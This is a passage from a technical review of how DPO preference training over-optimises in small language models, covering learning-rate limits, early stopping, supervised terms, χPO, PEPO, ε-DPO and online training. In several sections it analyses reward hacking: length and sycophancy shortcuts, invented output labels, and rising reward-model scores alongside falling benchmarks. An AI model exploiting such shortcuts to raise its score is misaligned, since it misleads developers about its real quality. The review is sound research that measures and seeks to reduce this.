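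The comparison with standard DPO is harder to interpret because RoPO also trained only about 0.015% as many weights, all in the query and value matrices of the attention layers, and used a learning rate of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁶. A large rotation preserves every angle but changes what each neuron responds to, so it can still move the model far from its reference. In RoPO, β and the optimiser's settings therefore still have to limit the size of the rotation.

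## Do these limits prevent over-optimisation in small models?

To show that a limit prevents over-optimisation, researchers need two runs that differ only in that limit, and a measure of quality other than the loss. Few experiments on models of up to about 4 billion parameters provide both. Some researchers set ordinary limits and looked for damage, but didn't train a less restricted model for comparison. Others varied a limit, but used a modified loss or a task that left the model little to exploit.

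### A short run that still did damage

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5 4B on questions about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The run was short, at 180 steps of 8 pairs each, or about 2.6 epochs. It used AdamW with a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01. The only trainable weights, 0.034% of the total, were in a LoRA adapter in 8 of the model's 32 layers. Yuan repeated the run with eight random seeds.

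The loss was not standard DPO:

L = −log σ(m) − 0.5 × log π(y⁺|x) / (length of y⁺)

Here m is the implicit-reward margin, computed with β = 0.5 and with each answer's log-ratio divided by the answer's length. The second term adds supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, which counteracts any fall in that answer's probability.

The training pairs were synthetic, and the two answers in each pair were easy to tell apart. In 378 of the 549 pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis, and the rejected answer was a version that GPT-4o-mini had cut to about half the length and stripped of numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171 pairs, the preferred answer was a correct command to a software tool, and the rejected answer named a random wrong tool.

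Yuan tested three skills with 160 questions each. For extraction, the model reads a passage and returns the company's stock ticker, the section and the filing date. For tool calls, it names a tool and its arguments in JSON, a structured text format. For routing, it replies with exactly one of five labels that classify the question. These are the average accuracies at each saved checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Steps | Extraction | Tool calls | Routing |
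|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Step 20 | 20 | 98.8% | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Margin m reaches 1 | 24–30 | 99.5% | 93.9% | 81.6% |
| Margin m reaches 3 | 84–98 | 98.8% | 89.1% | 58.7% |
| Margin m reaches 5 | 112–138 | 97.9% | 93.0% | 62.6% |
| End | 180 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |

A small, non-significant drop can mean that a skill survived or that the test was too weak to detect the loss, so Yuan set a stricter standard in advance. A skill counted as preserved only if two 90% confidence intervals for the change, one based on seeds and one on questions, both stayed within 5 points of zero, and the change was also within 5 points for at least seven of the eight seeds. Extraction met this standard, with a change of −0.55 points. Tool calls lost 3.5 points and narrowly failed because one interval reached −5.3, while routing lost 30 points.

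About 23 of those 30 points disappeared between margins of 1 and 3. This was partly because the model began to invent labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", which made up 20% of its replies at a margin of 3 and 11% at the end. Valid but wrong labels also contributed, and their share kept rising, from 15% at step 20 to 26% at the end.

The margin ended at 7.0 on held-out pairs and 7.1 on training pairs, so memorising the training pairs does not explain its growth. The objective was still improving on held-out pairs while routing got worse. But none of the preference pairs involved routing, so this is damage to an unrelated skill, often called an alignment tax, and does not show that the model had found a bad way to satisfy the preferences.

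The tool-call results come closer to showing over-optimisation, because the training pairs did teach that skill and accuracy still fell. But 35 of the 45 new errors across the eight seeds were wrong tickers, and only 7 were wrong tools. The model also started at 98.8%, so it had almost no room to improve. Yuan did not measure whether the long analytical answers, which most of the pairs covered, got better or worse.

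The run shows that a model can be damaged despite a short schedule and some weight decay. It provides little evidence about what decay can do, because over 180 steps a decay of 0.01 at this learning rate shrinks the adapter's weights by only 0.009%. The run also reused the adapter from supervised fine-tuning, so decay pulled the model slightly towards its state before that stage rather than towards the reference.

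Yuan did not train a comparison model with a lower learning rate or a different weight decay, and says the main missing control is a run without the supervised term. That term trains the model on long prose in more than two thirds of the pairs, so it could itself have harmed a skill that requires answering with one short label.

### Stopping earlier

Yuan's learning rate was constant, so the checkpoint at step 20 is the model that a 20-step run would have produced. The table above is therefore a fair test of training length.

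Stopping at step 20 would have avoided a loss of more than 20 points on routing, but it would have left tool calls at 91.9%, worse than at the end of the run. The average for tool calls then dipped again at a margin of 3 before recovering, so no single checkpoint was best for all three skills. Yuan acknowledges that some of the loss in the first 20 steps may have come from starting at the full learning rate without a warm-up. If so, a gentler start might reduce that early loss, which a shorter run would not do.

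A rule that stopped training at a margin of 1 would have kept routing at about 82%. Such a threshold is hard to reuse, because a margin that is safe with one weight format would stop training at the wrong point with another. Yuan trained adapters on the original model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and the final margin averaged 7.1. With the same adapters on the uncompressed model, it averaged 2.95.

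KL divergence measured on one skill can also miss damage to another. On the correct extraction answers, it levelled off at about 0.08 per token between a margin of 5 and the end of training. That is a small change, and extraction did survive, but the measurement did not reveal the damage to routing.

Chat quality also declined in longer runs. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, trained several small models with standard DPO for five epochs on about 73,000 pairs, mostly from UltraFeedback. For each epoch's checkpoint, they had two language models judge its answers to 805 prompts against those of the model before DPO, with a correction for length, and measured general ability with ten multiple-choice tests.

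With a β of 0.01, the win rate of SmolLM2 360M was 71.8% after the first epoch and 53.2% after the fifth, so a one-epoch limit would have preserved most of the gain. The peak may have come earlier, since an epoch was about 570 steps and the model was tested only once per epoch. At the same β, the win rate of Llama 3.2 1B fell from about 45% to 12%. Even at 45%, this model was losing to its starting point, so stopping there would have limited the harm but not improved the model.

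With a higher β of 0.05, Llama 3.2 1B's win rate reached 51.4% late in training, so a one-epoch limit would have ended that run too soon. The right stopping point therefore depended on β even with the model, data and learning rate held fixed.

The checkpoint with the best win rate was not the one with the best general ability. For each model, the table gives both, chosen from all epochs and values of β:

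| Model | Best win rate | Accuracy at that checkpoint | Best accuracy | Win rate at that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 16.3% | 32.8% | 33.1% | 6.2% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 71.8% | 35.0% | 36.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.5% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 46.6% |

For Llama 3.2 1B, the setting that gave a barely detectable gain in chat quality was 4 points less accurate than the best DPO checkpoint. SmolLM2 360M lost less accuracy and had a much larger gain in chat quality. SmolLM2 135M's chat quality never came close to its starting level.

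### Were these runs simply too aggressive?

The learning rates in the SmolLM2 runs were very high. Najafi and Fyshe trained all the weights of the 360M model at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and those of the 135M model at 5 × 10⁻⁴. These rates were about 6 and 60 times the best chat rate for Qwen3 0.6B in the sweeps by Mahadik and colleagues, which was 8 × 10⁻⁶. Llama 3.2 1B also had a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but with a LoRA adapter, where higher rates are normal. That rate was still ten times the one in Yuan's LoRA run.

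Najafi and Fyshe chose these rates by testing six between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for each model and keeping the one with the highest implicit-reward accuracy on held-out pairs. This accuracy was also highest at a β of 0.01 for every model, including Llama 3.2 1B, whose win rate fell to 12% at that setting. A developer who chose β by this measure would have picked the loosest constraint tested and ended up with a much worse model.

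With a different loss that Najafi and Fyshe propose, the 135M model reached a win rate of 68% at the same high learning rate. The learning rate was therefore too high for DPO's loss in particular, much as it was for OLMo 3 7B in the experiments by Dutulescu and colleagues. Lower learning rates might have delayed or reduced the decline in all three models, but the experiment did not test this, because each five-epoch DPO run used only the learning rate that the search had picked.

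### Lowering the learning rate

Twelve runs in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* varied both the learning rate and the length of training for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They tested two modified losses, which replace βΔ in the DPO loss with

AO: βΔ/q − k

WR: (βΔ − k)/q

where k is how strongly the labeller preferred the answer, from 1 to 3, and q is a scale between 0.5 and 2 that a small network assigns to each prompt. The preference data came from HelpSteer2, where 52 steps make one epoch. A reward model then compared the answers to 224 prompts with those of a standard DPO model trained for 104 steps:

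| Learning rate | AO, 52 steps | AO, 104 steps | WR, 52 steps | WR, 104 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.7% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 60.3% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 53.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.4% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The win rate shows no clear trend with learning rate or number of steps. On average, it falls from 56.8% at the lowest learning rate to 54.3% at the highest, and rises from 55.1% to 56.2% when the number of steps doubles. Each entry has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so both differences could easily be due to chance. In all twelve runs, the answers were slightly shorter on average than those of the standard DPO model, so they did not become long-winded either.

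One explanation is that none of these runs trained far enough to over-optimise. Their learning-rate budgets ranged from about 0.00004 to 0.0005. When Mahadik and colleagues trained a Llama model of the same size on a larger dataset, the best run for chat had a budget of about 0.004, eight times the largest here. The twelve runs suggest that the exact rate matters little when training is this brief. They do not show that a low rate would prevent over-optimisation in a longer run, and they do not cover standard DPO, which was used only as the opponent, at a single setting.

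The learning rate mattered even less in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, which used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Each preference pair had the correct label as the preferred answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one. The loss left out the reference model, and training used no weight decay.

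Accuracy was 89.75% at the lowest of three learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 89.61% at the highest, 2 × 10⁻⁵. On about 40,000 test questions, the difference is fewer than 60 answers, roughly what chance alone would produce. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.5 made just as little difference.

The same model could also train for a long time without getting noticeably worse. After nine epochs of supervised training, its best DPO checkpoint came in the fifth of six epochs, after about 11,000 steps. This fits the idea that over-optimisation needs a gap between the training signal and the goal. The training signal was a preference for the correct label, which was also what the researchers wanted and measured, so the model could not gain by exploiting style or length. The result is reassuring for classification, but it does not carry over to chat.

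A second task in the same study, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, shows that having too few checkpoints can easily mislead. The outputs were scored with chrF, which measures character overlap with Shakespeare's own text. With 65 pairs, one for each of 65 prompts, the score was best in the fourth epoch, 0.28 points above the starting model. With 325 pairs from the same prompts, no checkpoint beat the starting model. The study attributes this to repeating a narrow set of prompts, but an epoch on the larger set was also about five times as long. The first checkpoint on the larger set came after about 40 steps, by which time the run on the smaller set had already passed its best point. The gain of 0.28 was also no larger than the typical variation between sampling seeds.

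### What the SmolLM3 comparisons measured

Product developers usually want to know which settings give the best model, which is a different question from whether a limit prevents over-optimisation. Hugging Face ran its post-training experiments for SmolLM3 on the 3B model itself because the effect of a setting depends too much on the model to test it on another one. It judged the results mainly on benchmarks for mathematics, programming, science, tool use, instruction following, several languages and long documents.

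On these measures, Hugging Face found that APO, the DPO variant it chose for SmolLM3, did better than the standard loss. Preference training improved scores for mathematics, science, code, chat and other languages. But its examples were no longer than 24,000 tokens, whereas the model accepts up to 128,000, so it may have contributed to the loss of long-text ability that averaging later repaired.

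These benchmarks would reveal broad damage from an excessive learning rate, but not every shortcut. Some of the preference pairs used Qwen3 32B's answers as preferred and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, the same combination that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic in experiments by Blank and colleagues. None of the main benchmarks tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, so good scores don't show whether SmolLM3's settings limited this sycophancy.

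### Do smaller models need tighter limits?

In the summarisation experiments, Pythia 1B moved further from its reference model than larger models did, over-optimised sooner and relied more on length, perhaps because it had less capacity. The declines in SmolLM2 360M and Llama 3.2 1B fit this pattern, but the very high learning rates could explain them equally well.

In the Qwen3 sweeps, the 0.6B and 1.7B models did best in chat at learning rates about ten times as high as the best rate for the 4B model. This suggests that small models don't need tighter limits of every kind, and in particular don't need lower learning rates.

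A small model might tolerate a high learning rate and still need to stay close to its reference, but only if small models move less at a given rate. The Pythia experiments, which used one rate for all sizes, found the opposite. The two studies used different model families, data and optimisers, and neither was designed to resolve this. For now, model size is a poor basis for predicting the result of a sweep, so a change in size is a good reason to run a new one.

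Measurement is also harder in small models. Judges disagreed about which settings were best for Qwen3 0.6B, and the choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, the same 1B model won 47.3% of comparisons against standard DPO on one set of 400 prompts and 54.6% on another set of 800. A developer who saw those figures at successive checkpoints might have mistaken the difference for a real improvement.

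Automatic scoring can also show a collapse that didn't happen. When Yuan required an exact match, extraction accuracy at a margin of 3 appeared to fall to 62% because the model had started to write "1" where the expected answer was "Item 1". Once the scoring program accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%. The model had changed its style without losing ability, although the change would still break a program that expected the longer form.

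When a model starts with almost no general ability to lose, a stable score on general tests is weak evidence that training was safe. According to Hugging Face, models with 3B parameters or even fewer can work well as assistants, but performance usually drops steeply below 1B. SmolLM2 135M scored about 33% on the ten tests that Najafi and Fyshe used, only slightly above the 29% or so expected from random guessing.

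The preferred answers in standard datasets also come from other models, many of them much larger, and may be very different from what a 135M model would write. Yan and colleagues found that using answers from other sources made DPO less effective even for a 13B model. Some of the poor results in tiny models may therefore come from unsuitable data, which a lower learning rate would not correct.

Most of these experiments also used one random seed per setting. The effect of the seed seems to depend on the measure. Yuan's eight runs differed only in the seed, and they lost between 17 and 45 points on routing. A comparison of two settings with one run each could therefore have shown a 28-point difference from the seed alone. In the study with the twelve Llama runs, however, retraining three other DPO variants with a second seed changed their win rates on 800 chat prompts by less than 1 point.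 An average over many varied prompts probably varies less between seeds than accuracy in one strict format.

### Which limits have shown an effect

For models of up to about 4B parameters, the comparisons cover the three limits very unevenly:

| Limit | Effect on an outside measure | Little or no clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Chat ratings and benchmark scores in the Qwen3 and Llama sweeps, with the best rate depending on model and data | GPT-2 on paraphrases; DPO variants in the twelve short Llama 3.2 1B runs |
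| Shorter training | Win rates of Pythia, Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 360M; routing accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B | One epoch against two in the same twelve runs |
| Weight decay | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

Even the positive results in the table do not show that these limits strictly prevent over-optimisation. Stopping early avoids a decline by ending the run before it happens. None of the experiments tested whether a lower learning rate does more than postpone the decline. That would require training the slower model for longer, until it matched the faster one's learning-rate budget or KL divergence, and then comparing the two models' answers.

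These studies also measured quality more often than hacking. To tell whether a lower learning rate reduces shortcuts or only general damage, an experiment would have to track particular shortcuts, such as length or sycophancy, at several learning rates. Experiments on small models have tracked shortcuts at different values of β but apparently not at different learning rates, except for the length figures in the twelve Llama runs.

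## What do these limits leave untouched, and do changed objectives do better?

The main objection to relying on a low learning rate or an early stop is that they reduce everything the model learns, improvements as well as shortcuts, because neither setting depends on how good the answers are. For example, when Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on fewer pairs, it became less sycophantic but also worse at ranking answers.

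Rashidinejad and Tian add that staying close to the reference model can prevent a good result. If the data contain plenty of evidence for an answer that the reference model rarely produces, the trained model has to move far from the reference model to learn it.

Such caps require almost no extra resources, and a developer can use them without knowing what is wrong with the data. They help when the model learns useful behaviour before it learns a shortcut, as in the Pythia runs, but not when it learns the shortcut at the start. A better method needs information that caps do not use, such as which answers the data cover or whether separately trained models agree.

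### Adding a supervised term

The simplest change adds supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ) − s · log π(y⁺|x)

where s sets the weight of the new term. Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a remedy for over-optimisation.

The new term separates models that have the same DPO loss. In the earlier three-answer example, models A and B had equal losses, although model B almost never gave the preferred answer. With s at 0.005, the term adds 0.001 to model A's loss and 0.023 to model B's.

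The supervised term also matters more as training goes on. DPO raises log π(y⁺|x) with a strength of βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks as the margin Δ grows, while the supervised term's strength stays at s. With β at 0.1 and s at 0.005, DPO's strength is ten times the supervised term's at the start, and the two are equal once βΔ reaches about 2.9.

A supervised term trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, so it cannot remove a shortcut that those answers contain. It also does not protect skills that the preference data leave out. Yuan's run included a supervised term, and routing accuracy still fell by 30 points.

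### Covering one good model or all models

The theoretical case for the supervised term rests on how well the data cover different answers. Let π_d(y|x) be the probability that whatever process produced the dataset would write answer y. Barla and colleagues measure how well the data cover a model π by

C(π) = average over prompts of [sum over answers y of π(y|x)² / π_d(y|x)]

Lower values mean better coverage. Suppose three answers make up 49%, 49% and 2% of the data, and the first is the best. A model that always gives the first answer has a C of about 2, while one that always gives the third has a C of 50.

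DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered model, whose C is 50 here, because an unlucky label could make the rare answer look best. For a guarantee that depends only on the good model, C is 2. If the error shrinks as √(C/N), where N is the number of comparisons, the second guarantee needs 25 times fewer comparisons for the same error. If the third answer never appears in the data, the worst C is infinite and DPO's guarantee puts no limit on the error.

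The supervised term provides the better kind of guarantee only if developers know a distribution of answers that the data cover well. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, provides it if the reference model generated the answers in the dataset.

χPO strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With z = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), DPO uses log z for each answer, and χPO uses z + log z:

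L = −log σ( β[(z⁺ + log z⁺) − (z⁻ + log z⁻)] )

The full version also clips the expression inside σ at twice the largest possible true reward. The extra z comes from adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence is based on the average of (z − 1)² over the reference model's answers.

χPO barely differs from DPO for an answer that has become much less probable, because z is close to zero, but the difference is large for an answer that has become more probable. If the rejected answer keeps its reference probability and β is 0.1, DPO has to make the preferred answer about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference to reach an implicit-reward margin of 1, while χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as probable. χPO also separates the two example models, with a loss of 0.42 for model A and 0.49 for model B.

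Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the data. This is a serious limitation, because many real datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain answers from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that without this assumption, and with β at most 1/3, χPO can still put too much probability on a rare bad answer that happened to win.

Barla and colleagues describe a problem with three answers in which χPO settled on a worse answer, even though the best one made up 93% of the data. The reference model gave the best answer a probability of only 0.025%, so χPO's penalty treated it as the uncertain one. When the reference model matched the data, χPO beat DPO.

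### Keeping what separate adapters agree on

Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, needs no knowledge of who wrote the answers. It splits the preference pairs into L separate parts and trains a LoRA adapter on each. The adapters' loss is −log σ(βΔ + 0.1), where the added constant slightly reduces the margin that training aims for. The combined model gives each answer the lowest probability that any adapter gives it, rescaled to sum to 1:

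π(y|x) ∝ min over adapters ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x)

The exact version also corrects for prompts that appear in several parts.

A single misleading pair can be in only one part, so only one adapter learns from it. Take Rashidinejad and Tian's example of a bad answer that wins by chance, and suppose there are two adapters. This calculation leaves out the added constant and the correction:

| | Good answer | Second answer | Answer that won by chance |
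|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter that saw the misleading pair | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Adapter that did not | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Lower of the two | 42% | 16% | 21% |
| After rescaling | 53% | 20% | 27% |

DPO on all the data would give the good answer only 42%. When a good answer instead loses by chance, the same calculation gives it 44%, compared with 33% for DPO.

To correct for good answers that lose by chance, Rashidinejad and Tian update the labels during training so that untrustworthy pairs produce ever smaller gradients. Their full method, POWER-DL, beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.

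Neither example covers a shortcut that appears throughout the dataset. If preferred answers are longer in every part of the data, all of PEPO's adapters will learn to write longer answers, and taking the minimum will change little. PEPO is therefore better suited to chance errors than to biases.

Its guarantee applies to a finite set of prompts and answers, with nothing shared between them. The proof uses 3.5 × log(number of prompts × number of answers² / δ) adapters, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. That is about 7,600 adapters for one prompt, answers of 100 tokens and a δ of 5%, while the experiments used two to four.

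In those experiments, Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared the answers with those from before preference training. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped, even with a weight decay of 0.01. PEPO's rose and levelled off, with three adapters for an 8B Llama model and two for two 7B models. Adding more adapters to the 7B models made them worse, because each adapter then had less data. They also compared the best epoch of PEPO with those of the other two methods:

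| Model | DPO with supervised term | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

This test favours PEPO because UltraFeedback breaks the assumptions behind both alternatives. Barla and colleagues also used a different supervised term from the one above, applying it to rejected answers as well as preferred ones.

Some of PEPO's stability may come from an ordinary limit on training steps. With three adapters, each is trained on a third of the pairs, so after three epochs it has taken only as many steps as the DPO model takes in one. A comparison at equal step counts would show how much of the benefit comes from taking the minimum.

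PEPO also increases the compute needed to run the finished model. The exact method draws an answer from one adapter and often rejects it because the others assign it a low probability. After several epochs of training, it reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and evaluating 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. Using the adapters' minimum probability at each token instead cut this to 1.25 hours. Either way, the result is a set of adapters and a rule for combining them, so developers cannot train it further as a single model.

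### Adjusting β for each pair

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but let β vary. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how each pair would look if training had used a slightly different β. It does this by mixing the current model's logits, f, with the reference model's, f₀:

slightly lower β: (1 + ε)f − εf₀

slightly higher β: (1 − ε)f + εf₀

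It then compares the log-probability gap between the two answers at the lower, current and higher β. If the gap grows steadily as β falls, the loss for that pair uses β/(1 + ε). If it grows steadily as β rises, the loss uses β/(1 − ε). Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the adjustment needs no extra passes through either model.

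With ε at 0.01, each step changes β by about 1% at most, but the changes accumulate. If every pair favoured a lower β for 100 steps, β would fall to 37% of its starting value.

The estimate assumes that the current model is already optimal for its β, which is untrue early in training. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why larger values of ε gave worse results at first. The rule also has no outside measure of quality, so it cannot distinguish a gap that widens because the preferred answer is longer from one that widens because the answer is more accurate.

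On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from DPO's 26.8% to 35.6% with Mistral 7B, and from 40.3% to 46.4% with Llama 3 8B. The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, at 0.9 points with Mistral and 4.1 with Llama. In the Llama runs, a larger ε made both the win rate and the KL divergence grow faster. The method therefore seems to gain by letting the model move further from the reference model where that looks useful, rather than by holding it closer.

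### Training on fresher answers

Developers can also collect and label new answers during training, so that the labels cover what the model has started to write. This online training raised the peak in Tang and colleagues' experiments but did not prevent the decline.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a two-round version of DPO, starting from an 8B Llama model and the UltraFeedback pairs. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and a reward model chose the best from among these and the original preferred answer. They ran DPO with the winner as the new preferred answer, then repeated the process with the trained model.

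After two rounds, the model won 58.6% of comparisons with a model trained on the original pairs. Kim and colleagues report "no consistent evidence of reward hacking" because scores on general benchmarks stayed largely stable. The scores themselves are less reassuring:

| Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
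| Original pairs | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| One round of improved answers | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Two rounds | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

All four scores are lower after two rounds than with the original pairs, and the score for following precise instructions fell by 7.6 points. The win rate is weak evidence of better quality, because the reward model that chose the training answers also decided the comparisons. A rise in that model's score while other scores fall is consistent with over-optimisation.

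The benchmark results are also inconclusive, because extra training could explain the benchmark losses. The final model had two rounds of three epochs each, while the model trained on the original pairs had one. Kim and colleagues did train another model for two rounds on the original pairs, and the model with fresher answers won 54.1% of comparisons with it, but they compared those two only by the reward model's scores.

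Developers who use a reward model can also monitor what the trained model is being rewarded for. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that scores answers along three dimensions, which roughly separate qualities such as accuracy and safety. They track each dimension's share of the variation in scores. If one dimension starts to dominate, a controller reduces its weight and tightens the KL penalty.

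Unlike a cap, this monitor changes training only when the shares become unbalanced. With an 8B reward model, the method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for similar reinforcement learning with a single score. However, it uses online reinforcement learning, so it lacks DPO's simplicity. The monitor would also miss a shortcut that raised all three scores together.

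### Did DPO get equally good settings?

An alternative can look better than DPO simply because DPO ran with a poor learning rate or for too long. Settings alone made a large difference in the sweeps by Mahadik and colleagues. None of the main comparisons searched for the best learning rate and training length for both sides:

| Comparison with DPO | Learning rate | Training length |
|---|---|---|
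| PEPO | 10⁻⁵ for both | Tested after every epoch, but with fewer steps per adapter |
| ε-DPO, 7B and 8B models | Four rates tried for ε-DPO; DPO's scores copied from an earlier paper | One epoch for ε-DPO |
| ε-DPO, Gemma 2 2B | 10⁻⁶ for both | One epoch for both |
| Fresher answers | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both | Three epochs per round, with one or two rounds |

The Gemma test is the fairest comparison, and it is also the only one with a small model. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma on Anthropic's dialogues, using the same four values of β for each method. The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model, but the test used a single learning rate, which may have suited one method better than the other.

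Copied baselines can spread from paper to paper. Lee and colleagues took the 40.3% for DPO with Llama 3 8B from the paper that introduced SimPO, a DPO variant, and the same figure appears in the comparison by Umer and colleagues.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 DPO variants under common conditions, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, school mathematics problems and five random seeds. Standard DPO averaged 49.8%. These are some of the differences from it:

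| Variant | Difference in accuracy, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | +0.7 | 0.62 |

The study tests 19 variants against DPO, so about one would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. It therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performed worse.

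This result does not show that the variants are equally good. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, and a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test with five seeds. Of the two highest-ranked variants, ORPO includes supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and DPOP penalises a fall in their probability. Their scores fit the idea that keeping preferred answers probable helps, but the evidence is weak.

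The study measured mathematics accuracy, so it does not show whether any variant over-optimises less in chat. The setting seems to matter, since SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models in the table that Lee and colleagues copied. In a smaller test on writing product reviews, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that IPO, KTO, ORPO and another variant did not consistently beat standard DPO.

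### Does cautious DPO make later training worse?

Some developers follow DPO with online reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a more conservative DPO stage makes reward hacking worse during the reinforcement learning. If they are right, holding a model close to its reference could backfire.

They trained Qwen3 14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then trained each model further on school mathematics problems. The reward came from three 1.7B reward models, while accuracy on the problems served as the true measure. Their measure of hacking starts from the gap

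G = (reward now / reward at start) − (accuracy now / accuracy at start)

and adds up its positive values over the run. The total rose with β:

| β in DPO | Total positive gap | Disagreement between reward models | Entropy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.82 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | 0.81–0.82 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.81 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β lowers entropy, so the model writes less varied answers. In their account, the reward models disagree about these answers, and training exploits the disagreement.

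The measured entropies were almost identical, so they offer little support for this. After online training, the model with the highest β even gained a little entropy. Its answers after DPO were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other two models' answers were.

The theory also points the other way. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy cannot rise with β, but in their appendix they derive that it cannot fall. The derivation is right, because a higher β keeps DPO's ideal solution from concentrating probability on the best answers, which leaves more entropy.

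The increase in the total gap is also weak evidence, because three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues fit a curve to the three points and derive an optimal β of 1.08 from it, but as they acknowledge, a curve with three adjustable constants was bound to fit exactly.

The runs also differed in their online training. The coefficient of the KL penalty there was proportional to β, so it was nearly eight times as large for the highest β as for the lowest, other things being equal. Any effect could have come from that penalty rather than from the DPO stage.

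The gap is hard to interpret. It was negative for most of the training, which means that accuracy had grown proportionally more than the reward. At the lowest β it reached about −3 million. The formula adds about 10⁻⁷ to each starting value to avoid division by zero, so a model that solved no problems at the first check and 36% later would produce a negative gap of millions. The total counts negative gaps as zero, so it ignores large improvements in accuracy. Even the lowest β was three times the customary 0.1, so all three models were conservative by ordinary standards.
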